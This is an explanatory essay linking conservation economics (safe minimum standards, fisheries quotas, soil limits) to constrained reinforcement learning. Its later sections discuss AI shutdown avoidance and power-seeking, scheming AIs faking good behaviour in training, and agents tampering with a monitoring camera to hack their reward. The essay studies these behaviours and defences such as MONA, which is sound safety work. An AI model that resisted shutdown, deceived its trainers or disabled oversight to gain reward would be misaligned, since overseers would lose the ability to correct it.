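
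### The safe minimum standard

Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup, an agricultural economist at the University of California, developed the best-known version of this idea. In *Dollars and Sense in Conservation* (1951), a circular for farmers, he explained that some resources have a "danger zone". Once use pushes a resource into it, people can restore the resource only at great cost, if at all. Nobody could bring back the passenger pigeon after the last breeding birds died, and gullies can quickly make a field too expensive to farm.

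The safe minimum standard is a policy of keeping such resources above the danger zone. Ciriacy-Wantrup meant it as a first step, and society could later choose to conserve more. Since nobody knows exactly where the danger zone begins, some of the effort will prove unnecessary. He compared this cost to spending on defence or on preventing epidemics, which is moderate compared with the possible loss.

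According to Seidl and Tisdell (2000) in *Neglected Features of the Safe Minimum Standard*, another economist, Richard Bishop, added an exception in 1978 for cases where the social costs of keeping to the standard are "unacceptably large", and said that economics alone could not decide what that meant. Bishop and Scott later described the standard as a "soft constraint" in *The Safe Minimum Standard of Conservation and Environmental Economics*. Economists can estimate the cost of keeping to the standard, and the public can then decide whether to pay it.

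### When a floor works better than a price

A floor on a stock has an advantage over a price when nobody knows what the stock is worth, or when its loss would be permanent, so a mistake in the price could not be corrected. A floor can also work better when each additional unit used brings a larger gain than the last.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) prove in *Position* that in some problems no fixed penalty gives the right result. Their example is mathematical, but it could describe someone who gains 1 − √(1 − *g*²) from using a fraction *g* of a resource and should use no more than 0.6 of it.

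| Fraction used | Gain | Gain after a charge of 0.9 per unit | Gain after a charge of 1.1 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | −0.34 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The user takes everything if the price is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1, so only a limit leads the user to take 0.6.

Thresholds are another reason to prefer a floor. Margolis and Nævdal (2004), in *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems*, modelled something harmful, such as pollution, that builds up safely to a certain level. Beyond that level there is a risk of a permanent catastrophe. They found that stopping at the edge of the risk is the best policy if

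yearly damage from the catastrophe ≥ yearly cost of stopping there + *m*/*s*

Here *s* is how steeply the risk rises just past the edge, and *m* depends on the discount rate, the cost of cutting back and how fast the pollution clears. A manager doesn't need to know the damage or *s* exactly if their lowest plausible values satisfy the condition. But if the risk rises so gradually at first that *s* is zero, it is best to go slightly past the edge, however bad the catastrophe would be.

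A regulator who sets a floor, such as a minimum number of fish to leave in the sea, can still use a price to reach it. If the regulator overestimates the stock and sets too high a quota, boats may catch the full quota. With a fee on each fish landed, they stop when fish become too scarce to be worth catching. In simulations reported in *Landing Fees versus Fish Quotas* (Hannesson and Kennedy, 2005), fees did better when the fish stock grew unpredictably and estimates of it were imprecise, but quotas could do better when the availability of fish or their price was uncertain.

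### What a floor costs

The logistic model from the fisheries example gives the cost of a floor on the stock. With *r* = 0.04 and *K* = 100, a stock of *S* grows by 0.04*S*(1 − *S*/100) a year, and an owner can harvest that amount each year without changing the stock. The last column shows the present value of what an owner with γ = 0.95 could earn from a full stock.

| Floor | Yearly harvest with the stock at the floor | Largest yearly harvest that can last | Value to the owner |
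|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.00 | 100 |
| 30 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 86 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 69 |
| 60 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 58 |
| 80 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 32 |

A floor below 50 does not reduce the largest lasting harvest, because the owner can still keep the stock at 50. Raising the floor from 50 to 60 adds a margin of safety and reduces that harvest by only 4 per cent. At this impatient owner's discount rate, however, the loss is 16 per cent, mainly because there is less to take at the start. Whether the loss is "unacceptably large" therefore depends partly on whose discount rate is used.

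A floor stops the owner from destroying the stock but does not make the owner patient. In every row, the owner's best plan is to harvest down to the floor immediately and stay there. With a floor of 30, the owner harvests 0.84 a year forever, although letting the stock recover to 50 would raise the harvest to 1.00.

A stock at the floor can also fall below it in one bad year, so the floor has to be well above the threshold where collapse begins. Ciriacy-Wantrup's standard requires staying out of the whole uncertain zone above that threshold. Seidl and Tisdell criticise later economists who assumed that people could calculate the threshold and use the resource right up to it.

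Sometimes an owner will preserve a large stock without being told to. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, give an example in which a larger stock brings the owner extra returns. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the owner's best plan preserves the resource whatever its starting size. At 45 per cent, the best plan preserves a large stock but uses up a small one, so a regulator who kept the stock above the critical size could rely on the owner's self-interest to preserve it. At 47 per cent, however, the best plan uses up both small and large stocks and preserves only those in between, so no minimum stock would let the regulator rely on self-interest alone.

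### Limits in reinforcement learning

Engineers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, which consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads to each new state, and the rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost, *c*, and a budget, *d*. The program then looks for behaviour that maximises

E[Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup>*r*<sub>*t*</sub>], subject to E[Σ γ<sup>*t*</sup>*c*<sub>*t*</sub>] ≤ *d*

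where *r*<sub>*t*</sub> and *c*<sub>*t*</sub> are the reward and cost at step *t*, and E means the average over all possible runs. The cost might be 1 in any year when a stock is below its floor and zero otherwise. Turchetta and colleagues suggest that such limits may be a more principled way to represent environmental rules in farming than subtracting penalties from profit.

A common way to solve the problem is to train the program on *r* − λ*c*, where λ is called the multiplier. It acts as a price on the cost, and the training software adjusts it after each round:

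new λ = max(0, old λ + η × (measured cost − *d*))

The designer chooses the limit, and training finds a penalty that enforces it. The penalty rises while the program exceeds the limit and falls while the program is below it. The number η sets the size of each adjustment.

Ramirez and colleagues compared this method with fixed penalties on ordinary machine-learning tasks. One task was to remove half of a neural network's connections. Finding a suitable penalty took seven full training runs, whereas a method that worked directly with the limit needed one. In another task, a classifier had to give one category an average probability of at least 70 per cent. None of the fixed penalties they tried met this target, but the adjustable penalty met it over a wide range of settings. The adjustable penalty also solved the example in which no fixed penalty works, but only when its adjustments were damped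 enough. None of these tasks involved a resource that the program could deplete.

A very large fixed penalty is only a partial solution. *CSPO* (2026) explains that a smooth penalty for exceeding a limit generally reproduces the limit exactly only as its weight approaches infinity. Large weights also make training noisier and can make the program too cautious.

Limits are also easier to check. Ramirez and colleagues point out that relaxing a stated limit is a visible change, while reducing a penalty can pass for routine tuning. They accept that penalties suit goals open to compromise, and that a model that keeps to a limit in training may still break it on new data.

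### How a discounted limit can fail

The formula for a constrained process discounts costs as well as rewards, so a program can stay within its cost budget and still cause a permanent collapse. Suppose the cost is 1 for each year below the floor, the discount factor γ is 0.95 and the budget is 2. A permanent collapse that begins 45 years from now has a total discounted cost of about 1.99, which is within the budget.

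| Time below the floor | Discounted cost | Within the budget? |
|---|---|---|
| Three years, starting now | 2.9 | No |
| Forever, starting now | 20 | No |
| Forever, starting in year 50 | 1.5 | Yes |
| A 10 per cent chance of forever, starting now | 2.0 | Yes |

The limit forbids a three-year dip now but allows a permanent collapse from year 45 onward. Because it applies to the average over all runs, it also allows a one-in-ten chance of immediate and permanent collapse.

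A budget of zero would forbid all of these in theory. But a permanent collapse starting in year 200 would have a discounted cost of only 0.0007, so the program could miss it if its estimates were slightly off.

One solution is to stop discounting the costs. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a method that keeps a running total of undiscounted cost and lets the program take it into account. If the total exceeds the budget, the program receives a penalty for the entire total, divided by γ<sup>*t*</sup>. In year 50 this makes the penalty 13 times larger, which cancels the discounting. The drawback is that the reward drops suddenly at the budget limit, and the program's estimates of future reward have to capture that drop.

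### Limits that apply at every step

Another option is to require the program to keep to the limit at every step, so that good years cannot make up for bad ones. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026) describes a training method in which each violation carries a chance of losing all later reward. The formula also reduces the reward for the current step, so even a program that gives very little weight to later reward gains nothing from the worst violations of a hard limit. But a violation a tenth of the maximum size carries only a 10 per cent chance of that loss, and a program may still gain from it.

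Keeping to a limit today does not guarantee that anyone can keep to it later. The viability kernel is the set of states from which some plan can keep to the limit forever. Suppose the owner in the logistic example has to harvest at least 0.75 a year to feed a family, and the floor is 10. The stock grows by 0.75 a year when it is at 25 or 75. Below 25 it grows by less than the harvest, so it shrinks until it falls below the floor. The kernel is therefore every stock of 25 or more.

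A stock of 20 is twice the floor, but it grows by only 0.64 a year. It will fall below 10 in about 47 years, even if the family takes only what it needs. An inspector who checked only whether the stock was above 10 would find nothing wrong until then, when the family would have to go hungry or find food elsewhere.

The kernel can also be empty, as in the harshest of Rehm's fishing tests, where no stock of fish would have let all five agents eat indefinitely.

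### Preventing overuse or punishing it

When several AI agents share a resource, designers can block overuse or let the agents punish one another for it. Punishment has worked poorly in some tests. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), four players each received 20 tokens a round and decided how many to put into a shared pot. Letting players pay to punish others raised people's contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens, but lowered language models' contributions by 0.25 to 2.3 tokens. Some models punished the most conspicuous contributors, which gave the others no reason to contribute more.

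*Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated market of 18 agents in which a mediator guaranteed both sides of each trade. This worked better than costly punishments or a court that checked complaints, and the researchers concluded that preventing cheating was more effective than punishing it. Neither experiment included a resource that agents could deplete, so both are only indirect evidence about protecting one.

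A limit can also encourage agents to take more than they need. In *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026), four agents shared 100 units of computing capacity, and the system cut any request above 30 to 30. When the agents could see this cap, those that needed less than 30 tended to raise their requests towards it. If all four asked for 30, they would request 120 units, so a limit on each user may not protect the total.

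Agents sometimes write rules that nothing enforces. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports that one group required every member to contribute at least 1 per cent of its wealth and stated that any shortfall would be deducted automatically. The simulation could not deduct it, so each agent read the rule and decided whether to comply.

People have the same problem. California gave timber owners' own cutting rules the force of law in 1945, but according to Ciriacy-Wantrup, the state forestry board had not tried to enforce them by 1951. In *Prices versus Quantities*, Hansen, Jensen and Russell (2006) suggest that rule-breaking may be a more important source of uncertainty in fisheries than biology. Another paper with the same title reports that fees are better than quotas when regulators do not know how far fishers will comply.

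### Wrong floors and unmeasured stocks

A precise limit may have little science behind it. American soil conservation policy has long used a maximum tolerable erosion rate of 5 tons per acre a year. A USDA publication from the 1980s found little if any scientific basis for that figure and considered it too strict for soils where roots can grow deep. It found only a very limited basis for the lower limits used for other soils.

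This limit also applies to the yearly loss rather than to the soil that remains. An inch of topsoil weighs roughly 150 tons per acre, so losing 5 tons a year removes an inch every 30 years, close to the rate in Burt's plan for the Palouse. A farmer could keep to the limit every year and still lose most of the topsoil, unless new soil formed as quickly.

A standard can also require certain practices instead of results. Ciriacy-Wantrup favored this approach because it can be adapted to local conditions, but it also helps when a stock is expensive to measure. An inspector can more easily see whether a farmer has built terraces than measure how much soil has washed away. Seidl and Tisdell cite research showing that traditional communities often regulate how people harvest rather than how much they take. Such rules work only if the required practice protects the stock that is at risk.

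At Qiyang, a minimum soil pH of 5.5 would have required staff to lime the fully fertilised plots within the first decade, before most of the fall in yield. A minimum for phosphorus or potassium would not have led them to act, because the soil had more of both when the harvests were failing than when the trial began.

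## Does a longer horizon create dangers of its own?

A longer horizon gives an AI system more reason to look after the soil, but also more reason to gather resources, keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Some AI safety researchers therefore prefer to keep AI systems myopic. A system that depletes a field does limited damage as long as people can stop it, whereas one that resists shutdown could prevent people from correcting any of its mistakes.

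### Why most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) puts this concern into mathematical form. It defines an agent's power in a state as how much reward the agent could earn from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If every state has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. A state that lets the agent settle in either of two places has a power of 2/3, because the agent can choose the better one.

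An invented example shows why the horizon matters. Suppose an agent can either keep running or let its operators switch it off for good. If it keeps running, it passes through one intermediate state and then stays forever in whichever final state has the highest reward. Every state, including being off, has a random reward between 0 and 1. The table shows how often the agent gets more reward by staying on.

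| γ per step | Three final states | 99 final states |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 62.5% | 74.5% |
| 0.9 | 72.5% | 94.1% |
| 0.99 | 74.8% | 98.5% |
| Approaching 1 | 75.0% | 99.0% |

When γ is zero, only the next step counts, so neither choice has a general advantage. When γ is near 1, the final states determine which choice is better, and in the middle column being off is the best of four possibilities only a quarter of the time.

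Turner and colleagues' proof works without random rewards. They take any reward function that makes shutdown the best choice and swap the reward for being off with the reward for another final state, so that the new function favours staying on. When staying on leads to more final states than shutdown does, at least as many of the rearranged reward functions favour staying on as favour shutdown.

This result applies to agents that maximise their average reward, which corresponds to γ = 1. Turner and colleagues conclude that such agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. They also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, the best policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. An agent that acts daily and is patient enough to conserve soil would have a γ close to 1.

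The same reasoning also favours conservation. Turner and colleagues suggest that optimal agents tend to avoid breaking a vase straight away, because breaking it leaves them with fewer options. For an agent that maximises long-run reward, its own continued operation is one more stock that later rewards depend on.

### How much the theorem predicts

The theorem covers agents that act perfectly in a world with a finite number of states, all of which they can observe. It also requires the larger set of options to contain a copy of the smaller one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that most real tasks do not meet these conditions, but expect the main conclusions to apply to them too. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a thesis that includes this work, extends the theory to agents whose behaviour comes from training and may be far from optimal.

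A bigger limitation is that "most reward functions" gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, while engineers choose rewards deliberately. Turner and colleagues accept this but reply that it may still be hard to find a reward that avoids the problem. Ordinary rewards may even make the problem worse. A farming program that earns profit while it runs and nothing while it is off has a stronger incentive to stay on than the agent in the random example, where being off sometimes gives the highest reward.

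Power here also means only keeping many options open, which an agent can do without controlling anyone. Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand when power-seeking agents would take power away from others.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that earlier results depend on substantial assumptions about the situations agents face, though it still finds something importantly right in the idea that power is useful for most goals. It concludes that this idea is more likely to predict agents' behavior if they have a chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. By that standard, a program that can only choose a weekly dose of nitrogen is little cause for concern, however large its γ.

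### Agents that nobody can safely test

In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system whose objective is to maximise its reward has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop, given the opportunity, if they might one day withhold that reward. They argue that this applies to "long-term planning agents" in general, not just to those trained by reinforcement learning.

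Cohen and colleagues expect tests to miss the danger in sufficiently capable agents. Testers can't learn what an agent would do with a real chance to escape control unless they give it one, which would be dangerous. The researchers therefore propose that governments bar developers from building such agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

The proposal concerns only very capable agents, so it would not affect programs like those trained in CyclesGym. The case for a ban relies heavily on the claim about testing. If researchers could inspect an agent's internal workings well enough to tell what it would do, a ban would be harder to justify. The incentive also doesn't guarantee the behaviour, because training may not produce an agent that pursues its reward so single-mindedly.

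Training AI systems to pursue long-term goals may also give them goals nobody intended. In *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training to gain power, Carlsmith argues that such training makes motives for this deception more likely. His argument also covers training that uses short tasks to encourage long-term planning, so shortening the tasks would not necessarily solve the problem.

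### A short-sighted agent with a far-sighted overseer

A myopic agent can still do work that pays off later if someone else judges the future for it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe a training method of this kind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Whereas ordinary reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximise its long-run reward, a MONA agent maximises

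immediate reward + approval

where the approval is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Nothing that happens after the current step affects the agent's reward for that step.

This has the same structure as a one-season objective with a charge for depletion. The agent considers only the present, and the value of the future comes from outside the agent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the true long-run value of the state the action leads to, the myopic agent performs as well as the best far-sighted one. This follows from the Bellman equation. If the approval instead reflects what a particular expert could achieve from that state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. A charge for depletion requires someone to measure the stock being depleted, whereas an overseer can simply disapprove of a plan that leaves acid soil unlimed.

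MONA is mainly meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of actions that its designers would not want. An ordinary agent has an incentive to influence all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result of its action, including the overseer's opinion of it. A MONA agent can therefore gain by impressing the overseer now, but not by setting up a later reward.

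#### One experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulated 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into the hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want it to push in only one box, and a camera is supposed to end the task once the first box is in. An agent that tampers with the camera can push in both boxes and earn nearly twice as much.

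The researchers based the approval on how valuable each position would be to an agent that did the task as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final figures from the original training data, which cover ten runs of each method.

| Training | Tampered with the camera | Did the task as intended | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% | 0.7% |
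| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

When an agent had already learned to tamper every time, further training with MONA also replaced the tampering with the intended behaviour. This suggests that the method changes which behaviour earns the most reward, rather than just keeping the agent from discovering how to tamper.

#### What it costs

A MONA agent almost always earns less measured reward than an ordinary one. In the grid this was no loss, because the designers did not want the second box. In another test, language models judged invented loan applications and were not allowed to use the applicant's nationality. The researchers had set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, and an agent that obeyed the rule could average at most 0.4. The MONA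 agent averaged about 0.4, while the ordinary agent scored higher by using nationality anyway.

The method loses performance when a surprising strategy is also a good one. Farquhar and colleagues cite AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, which experts first took for a blunder. A human overseer would probably not have approved it. The researchers thought this loss too great for the systems of 2025 and developed the method for much more capable ones.

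#### An overseer that has to learn

The overseer in the grid experiment knew the exact value of every position, which no real overseer would. In 2026, Heath replaced it with two simple statistical models trained on examples, one to predict intended behaviour and the other to predict tampering. The best agent trained this way never tampered, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time.

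We cannot attribute the whole drop from 99.9 per cent to the overseer, because Heath trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. The absence of tampering is also weak evidence of safety, because an agent that usually fails at the task may not be competent enough to tamper. Heath acknowledges both problems. The experiment leaves open whether longer training with an imperfect overseer would produce a useful agent or bring back the tampering.

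### When the overseer misjudges a slow stock

Farmers and agronomists have often misjudged the soil, and an AI system's overseer could make the same mistakes. At Qiyang, pH on the plots given only nitrogen fell by about 0.08 a year on average over two decades. An overseer who compared plans one season at a time could have approved each season's nitrogen-only plan. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to keep each step small enough for people to evaluate accurately, but smaller steps make this problem worse because each one does less visible harm.

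*Non-Myopic Safety Filtering with Learned Intervention Cost-to-Go* (2026), a control theory paper, gives a limit on the effect of such errors. It considers a controller that looks one step ahead and relies on an estimate of all later costs. If that estimate is never wrong by more than ε, the controller's total cost over *N* steps is at most 2*N*ε above the lowest possible. Errors in different directions may partly cancel out, but an error that recurs every year can add up.

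In an invented example, liming costs $20 per hectare a year. The overseer believes that skipping it for a year will eventually cost $15 per hectare, but the true figure is $60. The agent therefore skips liming every year, with the overseer's approval. Each skipped year loses a net $40 per hectare, which adds up to $1,000 after 25 years.

An agent trained on 25-year results could discover this mistake, because the lost harvests would lower its reward. MONA removes this source of correction by design. When Farquhar and colleagues based approval in the loan test on how a fixed copy of the model would complete the task, the agent learned to exploit the copy and reward hacking returned. They therefore advise overseers to judge whether a plan seems good, without using its actual outcome.

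That leaves two safer ways to improve the overseer's judgement of a slow stock. The overseer can test the soil before judging each new plan, as long as nobody rewards an earlier step for how it turned out. The overseer can also learn about the distant effects of fertiliser from long-term trials that other people run, such as Broadbalk and Qiyang, whose results no AI system could have influenced.

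In the grid experiment, agents tampered more when the approval was very inaccurate than when they had no approval at all. A myopic agent could still do well when the approval contained some random error, especially if it looked a few steps further ahead. The researchers added these errors at random, whereas experts who have all learned to test for phosphorus and potassium would tend to make the same mistake.

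### Comparing three arrangements

| Arrangement | Risk of depletion | Risk of power-seeking |
|---|---|---|
| Far-sighted agent | Low if it understands the stock and controls it alone | High if it is capable and has the opportunity |
| Myopic agent with no correction | High for slow stocks | Low |
| Myopic agent with outside valuation or limits | Depends on whether people protect the right stock | Low, though it still gains by impressing the overseer |

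#### A far-sighted agent

One argument for far-sighted agents is that they may learn things about the soil that no overseer knows. Programs that trained on five simulated seasons managed nitrogen better than those that trained on one, and nobody had to specify the nitrogen's value. Designers can also limit what an agent can do. A program that can only set fertiliser doses cannot prevent its operators from switching it off.

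This reply works well for narrow tasks but less well for an agent that can spend money, write software and negotiate with people. A far-sighted agent also protects only the stocks that it will need. If it accumulates resources at others' expense, it might look after its own field and drain a neighbour's well.

Designers could reduce the incentive to avoid shutdown by rewarding the agent for what it leaves behind, as a landlord might pay a departing tenant for improvements to the land. If the reward equals the discounted value of what the agent would have received by continuing, it loses nothing by stopping. A smaller reward still leaves the agent an incentive to keep running, while a larger one gives it an incentive to get itself switched off.

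A moderately long horizon may combine both risks, because an agent has to look decades ahead to care about acidity at Qiyang but perhaps only a few days ahead to lose something by shutdown. In the invented shutdown example, staying on is already the better choice for the agent at a γ of just 0.5. Performance also may not improve steadily as the horizon lengthens. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, the highest possible total, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

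#### A myopic agent with no correction

An uncorrected myopic agent is the simplest to build and may be enough for many tasks. Farquhar and colleagues note that some tasks need no approval reward. If the only thing at risk is nitrogen that a farmer can replace next spring, paying someone to judge the distant future may cost more than it saves.

Advocates can also argue that depletion is the safer way to fail, because people can still switch the agent off and repair the damage, as staff at Qiyang did with lime. Eroded topsoil would have been harder to replace, so this arrangement suits stocks that recover quickly or that people can buy back, provided someone checks which kind the agent is using.

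#### A myopic agent with outside valuation or limits

The main objection to outside valuation is that an agent may still have to think about the distant future to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve, and it could develop long-term goals in the process. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA removes an incentive for multi-step reward hacking but is not guaranteed to prevent it.

The best reply is that a small error in a long-term reward can give an extreme strategy a high score, and a capable agent may find that strategy, whereas a small error in approval is more likely to produce a slightly worse version of something a person thought sensible. This reply depends on people judging the actions themselves. If the overseer approves whatever leads to the highest predicted profit, the approval can encourage the same strategies as a long-term reward for profit.

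Overseers will still misjudge stocks that change slowly, but people make those mistakes without AI too, and a myopic agent has less reason to stop anyone from correcting them. Limits, such as an enforced minimum soil pH, can prevent some of the damage that overseers miss.

What the overseer values also matters. If the overseer bases approval on how productive the field will be under any manager, the agent gains nothing by staying in charge. But if approval depends on how many future tasks the agent itself will be able to do, shutdown could lower it, and even a myopic agent would then have a reason to avoid being shut down.
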